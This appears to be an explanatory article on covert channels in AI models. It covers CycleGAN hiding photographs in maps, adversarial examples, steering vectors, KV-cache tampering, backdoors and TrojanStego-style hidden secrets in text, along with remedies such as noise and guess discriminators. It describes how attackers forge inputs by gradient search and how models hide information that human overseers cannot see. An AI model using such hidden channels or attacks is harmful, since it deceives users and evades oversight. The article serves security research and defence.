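# Covert channels in AI model outputs and activations as a route for attack

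## What a covert internal channel is and how an attacker could use one

A covert internal channel is a place in an AI model's outputs or activations that carries information another model can use but a human reader would not notice. Activations are the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes internally while it processes an input. The name adapts a term from computer security, "covert channels", which Butler Lampson used in 1973 for routes by which programs could pass information although nobody had built them for communication. For instance, one program might signal to another by changing the load on a machine they share. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *covert channel* as one that two cooperating entities use to get around a security policy. Its entry for *covert storage channel*, in which one party writes to a storage location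 and another later reads it, is closer to the AI case.

In AI, a covert channel has three parts. Something writes information into a carrier, such as an image, a list of numbers, a message or a block of stored vectors. People who look at the carrier do not see the information. A model reads it and behaves differently because of it. A faint pattern that no model responds to is therefore not a covert channel, and neither is a plain-English instruction on a web page, even a harmful one. Unlike NIST's definition, this one does not require the writer and reader to cooperate. The writer may be a model or an outsider, and the reading model need not be part of any plan. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes the first clear example, an image translator that turned aerial photographs into maps and stored details of each photograph in its map as a nearly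 invisible pattern.

### Why a sensitive reader is open to outsiders

A reading model G can decode a faint signal δ added to an ordinary carrier y only if G(y + δ) differs substantially from G(y), even though y + δ and y look the same to a person. For small signals, G(y + δ) is roughly G(y) + Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how strongly each output responds to each number in the carrier. Decoding therefore requires J to amplify at least some directions strongly.

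J depends on the model and the carrier, not on who supplied δ, so an outsider who can add a signal along an amplified direction will move the output as far as the intended writer would.

This does not let the outsider produce whatever output they want. Strong amplification in a few directions may allow only a few kinds of change, and the outsider still has to find those directions and get the signal into the carrier intact. Only experiments can show how much control the outsider would still have.

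### Adversarial examples

Researchers had already found this kind of sensitivity in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model responds to it very differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2014, that changes too small to see could make leading classifiers mislabel images with high confidence. An image x′ within a small distance ε of x is an adversarial example for a classifier f if f(x′) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a label the attacker chose beforehand.

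Tiny changes to an image can greatly alter a classifier's output, partly because their effects add up. A colour image 256 pixels square contains 196,608 numbers. A simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, with weights that average 0.01 in size. An attacker could shift every number by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, in whichever direction raises the score. Nobody would see the difference, but the score would rise by about 7.7. If the score is a log-odds, the odds would rise roughly two-thousandfold. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input, many behave similarly enough for the effects to add up in this way.

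The arithmetic does not explain why a classifier relies on patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are useful. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst small change an attacker could make to the image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier will learn a fragile, invisible pattern as readily as a tail or a pair of ears. An attacker can then make small changes to an image that flip its fragile patterns to indicate the wrong label.

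Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled throughout. They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when target classes were drawn at random and 43.7% when every class was mapped to a fixed wrong one, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

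The 43.7% is the stronger evidence, although it is lower. Gabriel Goh later found that visible features had helped the classifier slightly in the random version. Under the fixed mapping, they could only lower its accuracy, because they all point to the wrong class. A classifier that relied on them would score close to zero.

The experiment also fits the three-part definition. The alteration adds class information to the images, people see only mislabelled photographs, and a new model learns from the information they miss. In subliminal learning, which has much the same structure, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait.

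Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that adversarial examples can have causes other than the one in their 2019 account. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiments, again got classifiers that worked on normal images, and called the theory widely accepted but incomplete. They distinguished attacks that exploit real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. To tell the two apart, they checked whether an altered image also changed the answers of four sister networks trained from different random starting points.

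Slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the image reveals the difference. Ordinary attacks kept their false label 95.1% of the time after such changes. Crawford and colleagues also built attacks designed not to carry over to the sister networks, and 85.7% of these reverted to the correct label. Bugs made up a sizable share of the weakest attacks, while stronger attacks mostly used real patterns in the data. A covert signal that relies on a bug is therefore likely to be fragile and to work on only one model.

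In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. This finding has held up less well, because the images still contained fragile features. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a classifier trained this way got 2.0% of images right under a moderately strong attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples.

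*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current vision-language models remain vulnerable, even to an attack computed using only the component that processes the image.

### Activations, steering vectors and the KV cache

A language model splits the sentence "The train leaves at noon." into about six tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which every layer of the network then updates. In Llama 3 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so six tokens take up 24,576 numbers at any one layer. In normal use, nobody looks at these numbers.

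Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) writes an activation as a sum, h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction for a concept, such as "is in French", and each a is how much of that concept is present. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions therefore have to overlap, and a measurement of one concept picks up some crosstalk from the others. The crosstalk stays small on natural inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can craft an input that activates many overlapping concepts together.

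That gives another explanation of adversarial examples, located inside the network. In small synthetic networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that the perturbations from an automated search ran almost parallel to those calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more (1 would be a perfect match). They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to the 2019 account. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, measured about twice as much overlap in non-robust models as in robust ones.

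Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. Elimadi designated 70 of a toy network's 100 features as non-robust and made them thirty times fainter than the rest. Training on adversarial examples then made the network drop exactly those 70, though their faintness makes this result less surprising.

Someone with access to a model's activations can change them directly, without changing the input. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction d that changes the model's behaviour. The activation h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual method for constructing a steering vector, which takes the average activation over one group of examples and subtracts the average over a contrasting group. For example, subtracting the average for English sentences from the average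 for French ones would give a rough "French" direction. Adding this direction while the model processes "The train leaves at noon." may make it continue in French, even though the visible prompt is in English.

Turner and colleagues built steering vectors from a single contrasting pair in 2023, and a later method averaged over hundreds of pairs to get a cleaner direction. Results remain uneven, and a body of research, including *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), examines the problem. The same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because later layers process it together with everything else in the altered state. "Steering" on its own is a broader term for any method of changing a model's output in a direction the attacker chose, with or without a steering vector.

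The KV cache is the model's stored record of text it has already processed. At each layer, the model stores two vectors for every token of the train sentence, a key and a value. To produce the next word, it compares a new vector with all the stored keys, weights each earlier token by how closely its key matches, and averages the stored values using those weights. The cache exists so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word.

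A model's later words depend on its key-value cache rather than the text on the screen. If someone alters the vectors stored for "noon", the transcript still shows "noon" while the model continues from the altered vectors. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, changes to keys affect which tokens get weight, and changes to values affect what those tokens contribute. Some multi-agent systems now pass the cache itself from one agent to the next instead of text, a practice known as latent handoff.

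A backdoor, by contrast, is a behaviour stored in the model's weights that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored travel assistant could tell thousands of customers the correct noon departure time and give a wrong time only when a request contains an innocuous phrase that the attacker chose. People may see the phrase without realising that it has any significance. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors in pre-trained models can persist through later fine-tuning and extra safety training.

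### Where the channel comes from and what the attacker gets

Training can produce a channel unintentionally, as it did in the image translator. An attacker can also train one in, as with backdoors and TrojanStego, a technique for fine-tuning language models to hide secrets in ordinary-looking prose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a receiver of TrojanStego's outputs recovered 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy on new prompts, and with more than 97% after a majority vote over three generated texts. In other cases, such as adversarial examples against ordinary classifiers, no model puts anything into the carrier, and the attacker finds a sensitivity by searching for it.

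The practical test is whether the model was already writing to the carrier before the attacker arrived and, if so, who taught it to. The channel's origin affects who is to blame and whether a defender should look at the training objective, the model's supplier, or the inputs the system receives while running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that most malicious agent actions seen so far need no tampered weights. A clean model can do the same damage through prompt injection, in which a third party plants an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads.

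What the attacker gains also varies. In a leak, information reaches someone who should not have it, such as an outsider who learns when the train leaves. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) describes a leak in which a compromised software extension adds a coded vector to a model's activations and an observer later decodes the message from saved diagnostic files. In a failure, the model gives a wrong time or gibberish, and the attacker can't control which. In a chosen result, which is the only one of the three outcomes that counts as steering, the model says three o'clock because the attacker wanted that answer.

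Showing that an attack makes a system fail is weak evidence that the attacker can steer it, since enough random noise will break almost any system. Wang and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as effective when agents got questions wrong that they had previously got right. This shows that the attack did damage, but not that the attacker could have chosen which wrong answer the agents gave. Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted according to some judge, but this figure means little without knowing the judge's criteria.

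NIST's categories are slightly different. Its "privacy compromise" corresponds to a leak. Its "integrity violation" covers both outputs that are wrong and outputs that serve the attacker, so it does not separate failure from steering. "Availability breakdown", where users cannot get timely service, is another kind of failure. "Misuse enablement", where someone gets past a model's restrictions, usually involves a result the attacker chose.

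### What the attacker can reach

An attack also depends on which parts of a system the attacker can touch.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Where this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sending text or images | The input, either directly or through content the model reads later | A public chatbot; a web page that an agent visits |
| Supplying training data | Some of the examples a model learns from | Data scraped from the web |
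| Controlling one agent | Whatever that agent passes to the others | A helper agent that another company runs |
| Writing to memory | Activations or the KV cache while the system runs | A compromised server; caching or debugging software |
| Holding the weights | The model itself, if the attacker can also get the altered copy deployed | An open-weight model on a public hub |

Some intermediate levels of access are easier to get than they look. NIST describes how attackers might buy expired web domains that a published dataset still points to and put their own content there. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that a company could unknowingly adopt a tampered model from a public hub as one of its agents. Writing to memory usually requires more access. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and alter a system's internal states as it runs. They associate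 this access with self-hosted models, compromised infrastructure and third-party components that handle caches, and they exclude outsiders who can only send queries.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The strongest attacker that Baser and colleagues consider has the weights of every model in the system but submits only text, using the gradients to choose the words. An intruder on a caching server, by contrast, might be able to overwrite vectors without knowing the weights that produced them.

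An attacker who lacks a model's weights can sometimes prepare the attack on a similar model whose weights they have. Ilyas and colleagues expected this to work because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. They trained five network designs on their relabelled images, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic networks, the share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal directions became more alike.

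## How CycleGAN hides a photograph in a map, and how an attacker can write one there

CycleGAN trains two neural networks to translate images between a pair of styles, such as horses and zebras or aerial photographs and street maps. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for tasks without matched examples. The training data are two collections of images, one in each style, and no photograph needs a matching map.

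One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and the other, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y). (This notation follows Chu and colleagues; the original CycleGAN paper swaps F and G.) Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish real images from translated ones, one for maps and one for photographs. Training adjusts F and G so that the discriminators classify their output as real.

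Realistic output is not enough, because F could give every photograph the same convincing map. Something like this happened when Zhu and colleagues trained on street scenes with the discriminators alone. The model produced identical label maps whatever the photograph showed. They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, a penalty for failing to recover the original image after translating it to the other style and back:

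L_cyc = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

Here E is an average over the training images, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The penalty has ten times the weight of the discriminators' terms. Zhu and colleagues explained it by analogy with translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original.

### Why the details end up hidden

A street map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph shows. Two photographs x₁ and x₂ might differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree and still have the same correct map. Suppose F gives that map, y, for both. G can produce only one photograph from y, so by the triangle inequality

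‖G(y) − x₁‖ + ‖G(y) − x₂‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If F turns two photographs, x₁ and x₂, into the same map, G's two reconstruction errors add up to at least the difference between the photographs, however good G is. The total can only be lower if F produces two different maps, y₁ and y₂. The discriminator penalises maps that look wrong, so the difference between y₁ and y₂ has to be faint. To restore both photographs, G must amplify that difference into a large one between photographs, which requires a gain of ‖x₁ − x₂‖ / ‖y₁ − y₂‖.

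In principle, the discriminator could learn to detect the faint pattern. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) explain in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that this is hard because the discriminator never receives a real and a translated image of the same content, so it has nothing to compare the translation with.

Suppose, as a toy example with invented numbers, that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and G multiplies any departure from the plain map colour by 100. To make one pixel of the photograph brighter by 0.8, F has to change the map by 0.8/100 = 0.008, which is about 2 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file and too little for anyone to notice. With a gain of 1, F would have to change the map by about 205 levels. But the gain of 100 also magnifies accidental errors, so an error of 0.01 in the map, less than 3 levels, would shift the photograph by 1.0, the whole range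 from black to white. In a real G, each output pixel depends on a whole neighbourhood of the map instead of a single multiplication, but the same trade-off applies.

### What Chu and colleagues found in the maps

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then used F to turn new photographs into maps and G to turn those maps back into photographs. The reconstructions nearly matched the originals, even in details that the maps did not show. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the right places, although the map showed the area as blank grey. Zhu and colleagues had noticed earlier that reconstructions were often close, even for maps and aerial photographs, but they did not explain how.

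To find out how the map carried the missing details, Chu and colleagues added random noise to maps made from 50 photographs and measured how much G's output changed. The change was close to its maximum once the noise reached about 3 of 256 levels. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Both treatments leave the visible map almost unchanged, so G must have been getting the details from a faint, fine-grained pattern.

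They then edited two extra trees into a photograph and ran F on both versions. Subtracting one map from the other isolated the pattern that F had added for the trees. When they added this pattern to an unrelated map and ran G on the result, tree-like marks often appeared in the photograph, but not reliably, even when they strengthened the pattern. F's code for a tree therefore seems to depend on the surrounding map, so an attacker could not simply collect such patterns and paste them into any map.

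### How widely the hiding occurs

Later work leaves little doubt that CycleGAN hides information in its output. Bashkirova and colleagues trained it to turn video game frames into label maps, with one colour for buildings and another for trees. In one frame the model labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet it restored the car perfectly when it converted the map back into a frame.

They also tested this directly by replacing every pixel of a translated map with the nearest colour in the fixed palette that label maps should use. This wipes out faint variations and leaves the visible content almost unchanged. If G relied on the visible map alone, its reconstruction error would hardly change. On their scale, the average error rose by 27.4 for game frames and by 21.8 for aerial photographs. Random noise did the same kind of damage as in the 2017 experiments, although for game frames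 the damage levelled off when the noise reached about 10 of 256 levels instead of 3. The tolerance for noise evidently depends on the data and the model.

Lost information doesn't fully explain the hiding, though. Bashkirova and colleagues ran a third task in which the two styles matched one to one. The model had to replace one computer-generated actor with another, in the same pose and against the same background. F didn't need to hide anything here, but the researchers still found signs of a hidden signal.

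*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives an even clearer example, using CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into synthetic microscope images. In a severe case, only one nucleus was visible in the generated image, yet the second network restored the full drawing almost perfectly. Boosting the local contrast revealed a pattern in the apparently empty background. The generated image could have shown every nucleus in the drawing, but the discriminator did little to encourage this, because an image with few nuclei looks as real as one with many. A good reconstruction requires hidden information when the translation is many-to-one, but the cycle-consistency loss can lead to hiding even when the image could show the same information visibly.

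A model can also hide information when the cycle starts with the less detailed image, since maps contain place names that satellite images lack. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that turn a map into a normal-looking satellite image and then restore the correct town names from it. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) describes a less well-hidden case, in which the loss forces the generator to encode colour information in the edges of objects.

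The problem also occurs in medical imaging, where it can affect a network that took no part in the training. In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) used CycleGAN to make images of kidney tissue treated with one stain look as if the tissue had been treated with another. A separate network, trained on real images of the second stain, then outlined the kidney's filtering units. It scored 0.852 out of 1 on translations from two chemical stains and 0.695 on translations from two antibody stains, which mark features that the second stain does not show. Nisar and colleagues attribute the gap to imperceptible noise that CycleGAN adds to encode those features. Worse translations may also explain some of the gap, since the antibody stains look less like the target stain.

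Newer image translators can work differently from CycleGAN and still be trained with a loss that rewards hiding information. *CycleDiff* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and its training includes a cycle-consistency loss. That is a good reason to test such a model for hidden signals, though the loss alone does not prove that it has any.

### Writing a chosen photograph into a map

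Chu and colleagues next asked whether someone other than F could use the channel. Given a target photograph x\*, they looked for a map that G would turn into it:

y\* = argmin over y of ‖G(y) − x\*‖

"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" started from an arbitrary map y₀, held G fixed, and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until G's output was close to the target photograph x\*. The resulting map looked the same as y₀, but G turned it into the target photograph. This worked with more than one starting map, so the photograph need not have anything to do with the place on the map.

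y\* resembles y₀ because the search starts at y₀ and G responds sharply to small changes, though the formula doesn't require the resemblance. A small change δ shifts G's output by roughly Jδ, where J is again the matrix of G's sensitivities, so the attacker needs Jδ to equal x\* − G(y₀). If J amplifies the relevant directions a hundredfold, δ can be a hundred times smaller than the change it produces, as in the toy example. If G were exactly linear and the error were squared, gradient descent from y₀ would settle on the solution closest to y₀. A real G is not linear, but the linear case helps to explain why the search can succeed without producing maps that look altered.

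This white-box attack requires G's weights and a way to get the altered map to G, but not F, the training data or any influence over training. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how a similar attack might work against image compression. In its example, the victim chooses a kitten picture from a web page and sends it in compressed form, and the recipient's software reconstructs a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. With CycleGAN, an attacker could similarly alter a map of farmland so that a rendering service turns it into an aerial view of an airport.

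JPEG compression destroys F's hidden signal, and it would probably destroy a forged one that wasn't designed to survive it. An attacker who knows how an image will be processed can sometimes allow for it. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) describes attacks on StarGAN, a translator that changes features such as hair colour in photographs of faces. When the attackers knew exactly how the system would blur its input and computed gradients through the blur, they visibly damaged 89.6% of outputs, compared with 100% without blurring. Forging a particular photograph is harder than causing damage, so the success rate for forgery may be lower.

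### How training resembles the attack

The photograph half of the cycle-consistency loss has almost the same form as the attack:

| | What changes | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One map, y | ‖G(y) − x\*‖ for one chosen photograph |
| Training | The weights of F and G | The average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ over all photographs |

Substituting F(x) for y and x for x\* turns the first expression into the second. The attack searches for one map that makes G produce one photograph, while training teaches F to produce such a map for any photograph in one pass. The discriminator keeps the map close to something that looks ordinary, as the starting map does in the attack.

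An ordinary attacker has to take G as it is, but training also changes G's weights to reduce the same error. Chu and colleagues describe G as cooperating in the attack, because each update can make it more responsive to faint patterns in its input. They conclude that the cycle-consistency loss makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable. If they are right, ordinary training would, as a side effect, give outsiders a way to attack the model.

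### Whether the cycle loss is to blame

Chu and colleagues show convincingly that G can be steered, but they present the results as example images, with no success rate. It is unclear how often the search fails, how close the forged photographs usually come to their targets, or whether some targets are much harder than others. The claim that CycleGAN is especially vulnerable also needs a comparison with models trained without the loss.

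For that comparison they relied on earlier papers about variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to make VAEs rebuild a different image from the one they received. They used 25 pairs of original and target images from each of two collections, handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. Small changes to the input left the output almost unchanged, and moving the output closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in visible distortion of the input. Attacking the output directly, as Chu and colleagues did with G, only made it blurrier, so Tabacof and colleagues attacked the compressed numbers instead.

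Kos and colleagues, however, also attacked the output of VAEs directly, in what they believed was a similar way, and found the method very successful. The comparison is also uneven in image size and compression. A handwritten digit in the standard collection has 784 pixels, and the VAE compressed it to 20 numbers. CycleGAN's maps are far larger, which gives an attacker many more small changes to add up, and G has no comparably narrow bottleneck. Either difference could make CycleGAN easier to steer, regardless of the cycle loss.

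Results from Bashkirova and colleagues also make it doubtful that VAEs are safe by design. They tested UNIT, a translator that uses VAEs as generators but is trained with a cycle-consistency loss. On aerial photographs, UNIT was about twice as sensitive to random noise as CycleGAN (a score of 528 against 251), although it was somewhat less sensitive on game frames. The result on aerial photographs fits the view that the loss matters more than the architecture, but sensitivity to noise is only indirect evidence about steering.

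Ruiz and colleagues attacked four translators under similar limits, counting an attack as successful if it distorted the output very noticeably. The figures below are for changes of at most 0.05 to any pixel value. In the one-step attack they computed the gradient once, and in the iterative attack they refined the change over 20 steps.

| Translator | Round-trip penalty in training? | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
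|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN (faces) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD (street scenes) | No | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN (horses) | Yes | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN (Monet paintings) | Yes | 22% | 100% |
| GANimation (facial expressions) | Yes | 0% | 34.9% |

These figures show that a translator can be very fragile without a round-trip penalty and fairly sturdy with one. GANimation may be sturdy because it redraws only selected parts of the face and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The test doesn't closely match the 2017 attack, because it mostly measured damage to the output rather than whether an attacker could steer it, and neither CycleGAN task had as large a gap in detail between its two kinds of image as there is between photographs and maps.

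Ruiz and colleagues ran one experiment in which they chose the output in advance and measured how close the model came to it. They altered photographs so that GANimation would return them unchanged instead of giving the person a new expression. With an alteration designed to work for every expression, the average difference between input and output fell from 0.091 to 0.0004. This shows that an attacker can steer the model towards a chosen output, but the target was unusually easy because the model had already learned to leave parts of a picture unchanged. Forging an unrelated aerial photograph would require much more from the channel.

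The best evidence that the loss is responsible comes from CycleGAN's own training. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to forge a convincing photograph shrank as training went on, as one would expect if G were becoming steadily more responsive to faint patterns. Another possible reason is that G cannot draw convincing photographs of any kind early in training, so forging one then would be harder.

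To distinguish between these explanations, one could train the same G on the same maps with and without the cycle-consistency loss, then run the targeted attack on both. Bashkirova and colleagues came closest to this test when they trained a version of CycleGAN with an extra discriminator to discourage hiding. This version's sensitivity to noise fell by about half on game frames but by only 6% on aerial photographs, the kind of image Chu and colleagues had used to demonstrate the attack.

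## Training image translators not to hide information

A cycle-consistency loss rewards a translator for any signal that helps rebuild the original image, including one that nobody can see. A developer can disrupt the signal before the reconstructing network reads it, train a discriminator to detect it, reduce the reward for reconstruction, or provide an explicit channel for the information missing from the translated image. Most research on these remedies aims to improve translations rather than security.

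### Noise, filters and denoisers

Bashkirova and colleagues added random noise Δ to each translated image before the model reconstructed the original from it. With F again turning a photograph x into a map and G turning a map into a photograph, the loss becomes

L_noisy = ‖G(F(x) + Δ) − x‖₁

For maps and video game frames, the noise was set to about 8 of 256 brightness levels, the smallest amount that made reconstructions lose details the translated image should not contain, such as road texture.

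In the earlier toy example, G has a gain of 100. It would turn noise of 8 levels (about 0.03) into an error of 3, three times the distance from black to white. To keep the error below 0.1, training has to reduce the gain to about 3. F would then have to change the map by about 68 levels to brighten one pixel of the photograph by 0.8, and a discriminator could easily detect that.

Noise does not fully prevent hiding, because F can repeat one piece of information across many pixels and G can average them. Averaging 100 pixels cuts independent noise tenfold, so a coarse hidden signal may survive noise that would destroy a detailed one.

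Another option is to remove the hidden signal instead of drowning it out. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) placed a denoising network between the two generators. Their synthetic images worked better than those from a standard CycleGAN for the intended use, adapting a scene-labelling network from day to night.

Utz and colleagues used a simpler filter that splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG does, and deletes the finest half. They compared it with noise and a denoiser on their cell images by training a separate network for each method to find nuclei. The training data paired generated images with the reconstructed drawings, so a nucleus that CycleGAN had hidden in an image became a false label. On the more varied of their two collections, under a strict matching rule, the network's F1 score (which penalises both missed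 and spurious nuclei) was 43.3% with ordinary CycleGAN, 67.4% with the filter, 62.4% with the denoiser and 44.5% with noise.

The figure for noise is an average of three runs. Their results had a spread of 36 points, probably because noise made training unstable. Both noise and the filter seemed to remove the hidden signal. With the denoiser, some nuclei that were not visible in the image still reappeared in the reconstruction. The denoiser's weights stay fixed during training, so F may have learned patterns that the denoiser lets through.

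### The guess discriminator and the lower weight

Bashkirova and colleagues added a "guess" discriminator, D, which can compare a real and a generated image of the same content. It receives an input image z and its round-trip reconstruction ẑ in random order, and estimates the probability that the first one is the reconstruction. The guess loss is its error:

L_guess = D(z, ẑ) with probability ½, or 1 − D(ẑ, z) with probability ½

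D learns to make this small, while F and G learn to make it large. If z is a real map, ẑ is the map that F draws after G has turned z into a photograph. Both maps should show the same streets, so if F adds a faint pattern, D can use it to tell ẑ from z. The benefit is less obvious for photographs, because a reconstruction with the wrong roof colours is also easy to spot, so training still encourages F to hide the right colours in its maps.

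Bashkirova and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to reconstructing the richer kind of image, here the photograph:

L_cyc = λ_photo‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + λ_map‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁, with λ_photo < λ_map

This makes hiding information less rewarding, but no easier to detect or disrupt. The paper reports that it substantially improved the generated images, but gives no separate figures for its effect. In the paper's appendix, however, an ordinary CycleGAN with lower weights and no other remedy produced unreliable translations of game frames.

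Different loss weights also make the guess loss harder to assess. On aerial photographs, the version with the guess loss used cycle-loss weights of 1 and 2, while ordinary CycleGAN used 10 and 10, so some of the improvement could come from the weaker cycle loss.

### What the remedies changed

Bashkirova and colleagues looked for hidden signals in the translators CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT. MUNIT extends UNIT by separating an image's content from its style, so it can produce several translations of one image. It normally has no explicit cycle-consistency loss, but they added one because it improved the translations. They tried the remedies only on CycleGAN.

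The researchers trained the models on 1,098 aerial photographs with maps, 7,500 frames from the game GTA with label maps, and 1,561 images of each of two computer-generated actors from the SynAction collection. They trained the models without telling them which images matched, but used the matching pairs to score the results.

Their "quantized reconstruction honesty" turns the palette test described earlier into a score:

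RH = average of ( ‖G(⌊F(x)⌋) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean replacing every pixel with the nearest colour in the map's palette. A score near zero means G reconstructs the photograph equally well without the faint variations. Noise sensitivity measures how much the reconstruction changes as noise in the translated image grows from zero to about 25 levels. In the table, accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly, averaged across classes, and lower is better for the other two measures.

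| Model | GTA: accuracy | GTA: honesty | GTA: noise sensitivity | Maps: accuracy | Maps: honesty | Maps: noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.23 | 27.4 | 446.9 | 0.23 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| CycleGAN + noise | 0.24 | 9.2 | 94.2 | 0.24 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| CycleGAN + guess loss | 0.24 | 11.4 | 212.6 | 0.24 | 7.5 | 235.4 |
| CycleGAN + both | 0.24 | 6.1 | 150.6 | 0.25 | −0.45 | 238.3 |
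| UNIT | 0.08 | 6.4 | 361.5 | 0.21 | 19.6 | 528.2 |
| MUNIT + cycle loss | 0.13 | 2.5 | 244.9 | 0.15 | 21.4 | 687.3 |

Both remedies greatly reduced CycleGAN's reliance on faint variations. Bashkirova and colleagues added a combination of the two in the final version of their paper, and it brought the honesty score on maps to about zero. Translation accuracy barely changed. With the guess loss, some hiding remained on game frames, where the model still restored road markings that the label map does not show.

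A good honesty score doesn't guarantee a good translation. MUNIT has the best score on game frames but gets only 13% of labels right. Rounding to the palette removes only faint variations, so it would miss information that a model encodes in its choice of palette colours.

Sensitivity to noise is a weak test of noise training, because the training exposes the model to much the same disturbance. A peer reviewer of the paper by Bashkirova and colleagues made this point and was not surprised that noise training scored best. Even so, noise training lowered sensitivity by only 12% on maps, compared with 79% on game frames.

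With both remedies, the honesty score on maps fell to about zero, but noise sensitivity fell by only 5%. The honesty score mainly measures whether G relies on faint details that F writes. An outsider writes their own signal, so their attack depends on how strongly G responds to small changes in general. Even if F stopped hiding photographs in maps, G could still be vulnerable to forged maps. However, the sensitivity score also covers fairly strong noise, so an improvement at the faintest levels might not show up in it.

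### Hiding when no information is missing

Chu and colleagues blamed the hiding on unequal information between the two sets of images, but Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of it in the SynAction task, where the model replaces one actor with another and each image has one correct counterpart. The remedies improved the translations on this task too.

| CycleGAN version | Translation error | Noise sensitivity |
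|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With guess loss | 23.6 | 2.4 |
| With both | 23.1 | 1.35 |

Hiding a faint copy of the input may be easier to learn than drawing the other actor correctly. Once F and G have learned to do this, improving the visible translation does little to reduce the cycle-consistency loss. That would explain why the translation error fell by about a third when noise disrupted the hidden copy.

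The evidence of hiding is less direct than for maps, because images of actors have no fixed palette, so they have no honesty score. Training with noise also discourages overfitting, which could improve translations even if the model had hidden nothing. But the guess loss gave a similar improvement without adding noise, and the hidden nuclei in the cell images are also evidence of hiding, so removing the inequality may not be enough to stop it.

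### Giving the information an open channel

This matters for a remedy that Chu and colleagues proposed but did not test, which was to add a fourth channel to the map alongside red, green and blue. F could store roof colours and tree positions there, so G would have less need to amplify faint differences in the visible map.

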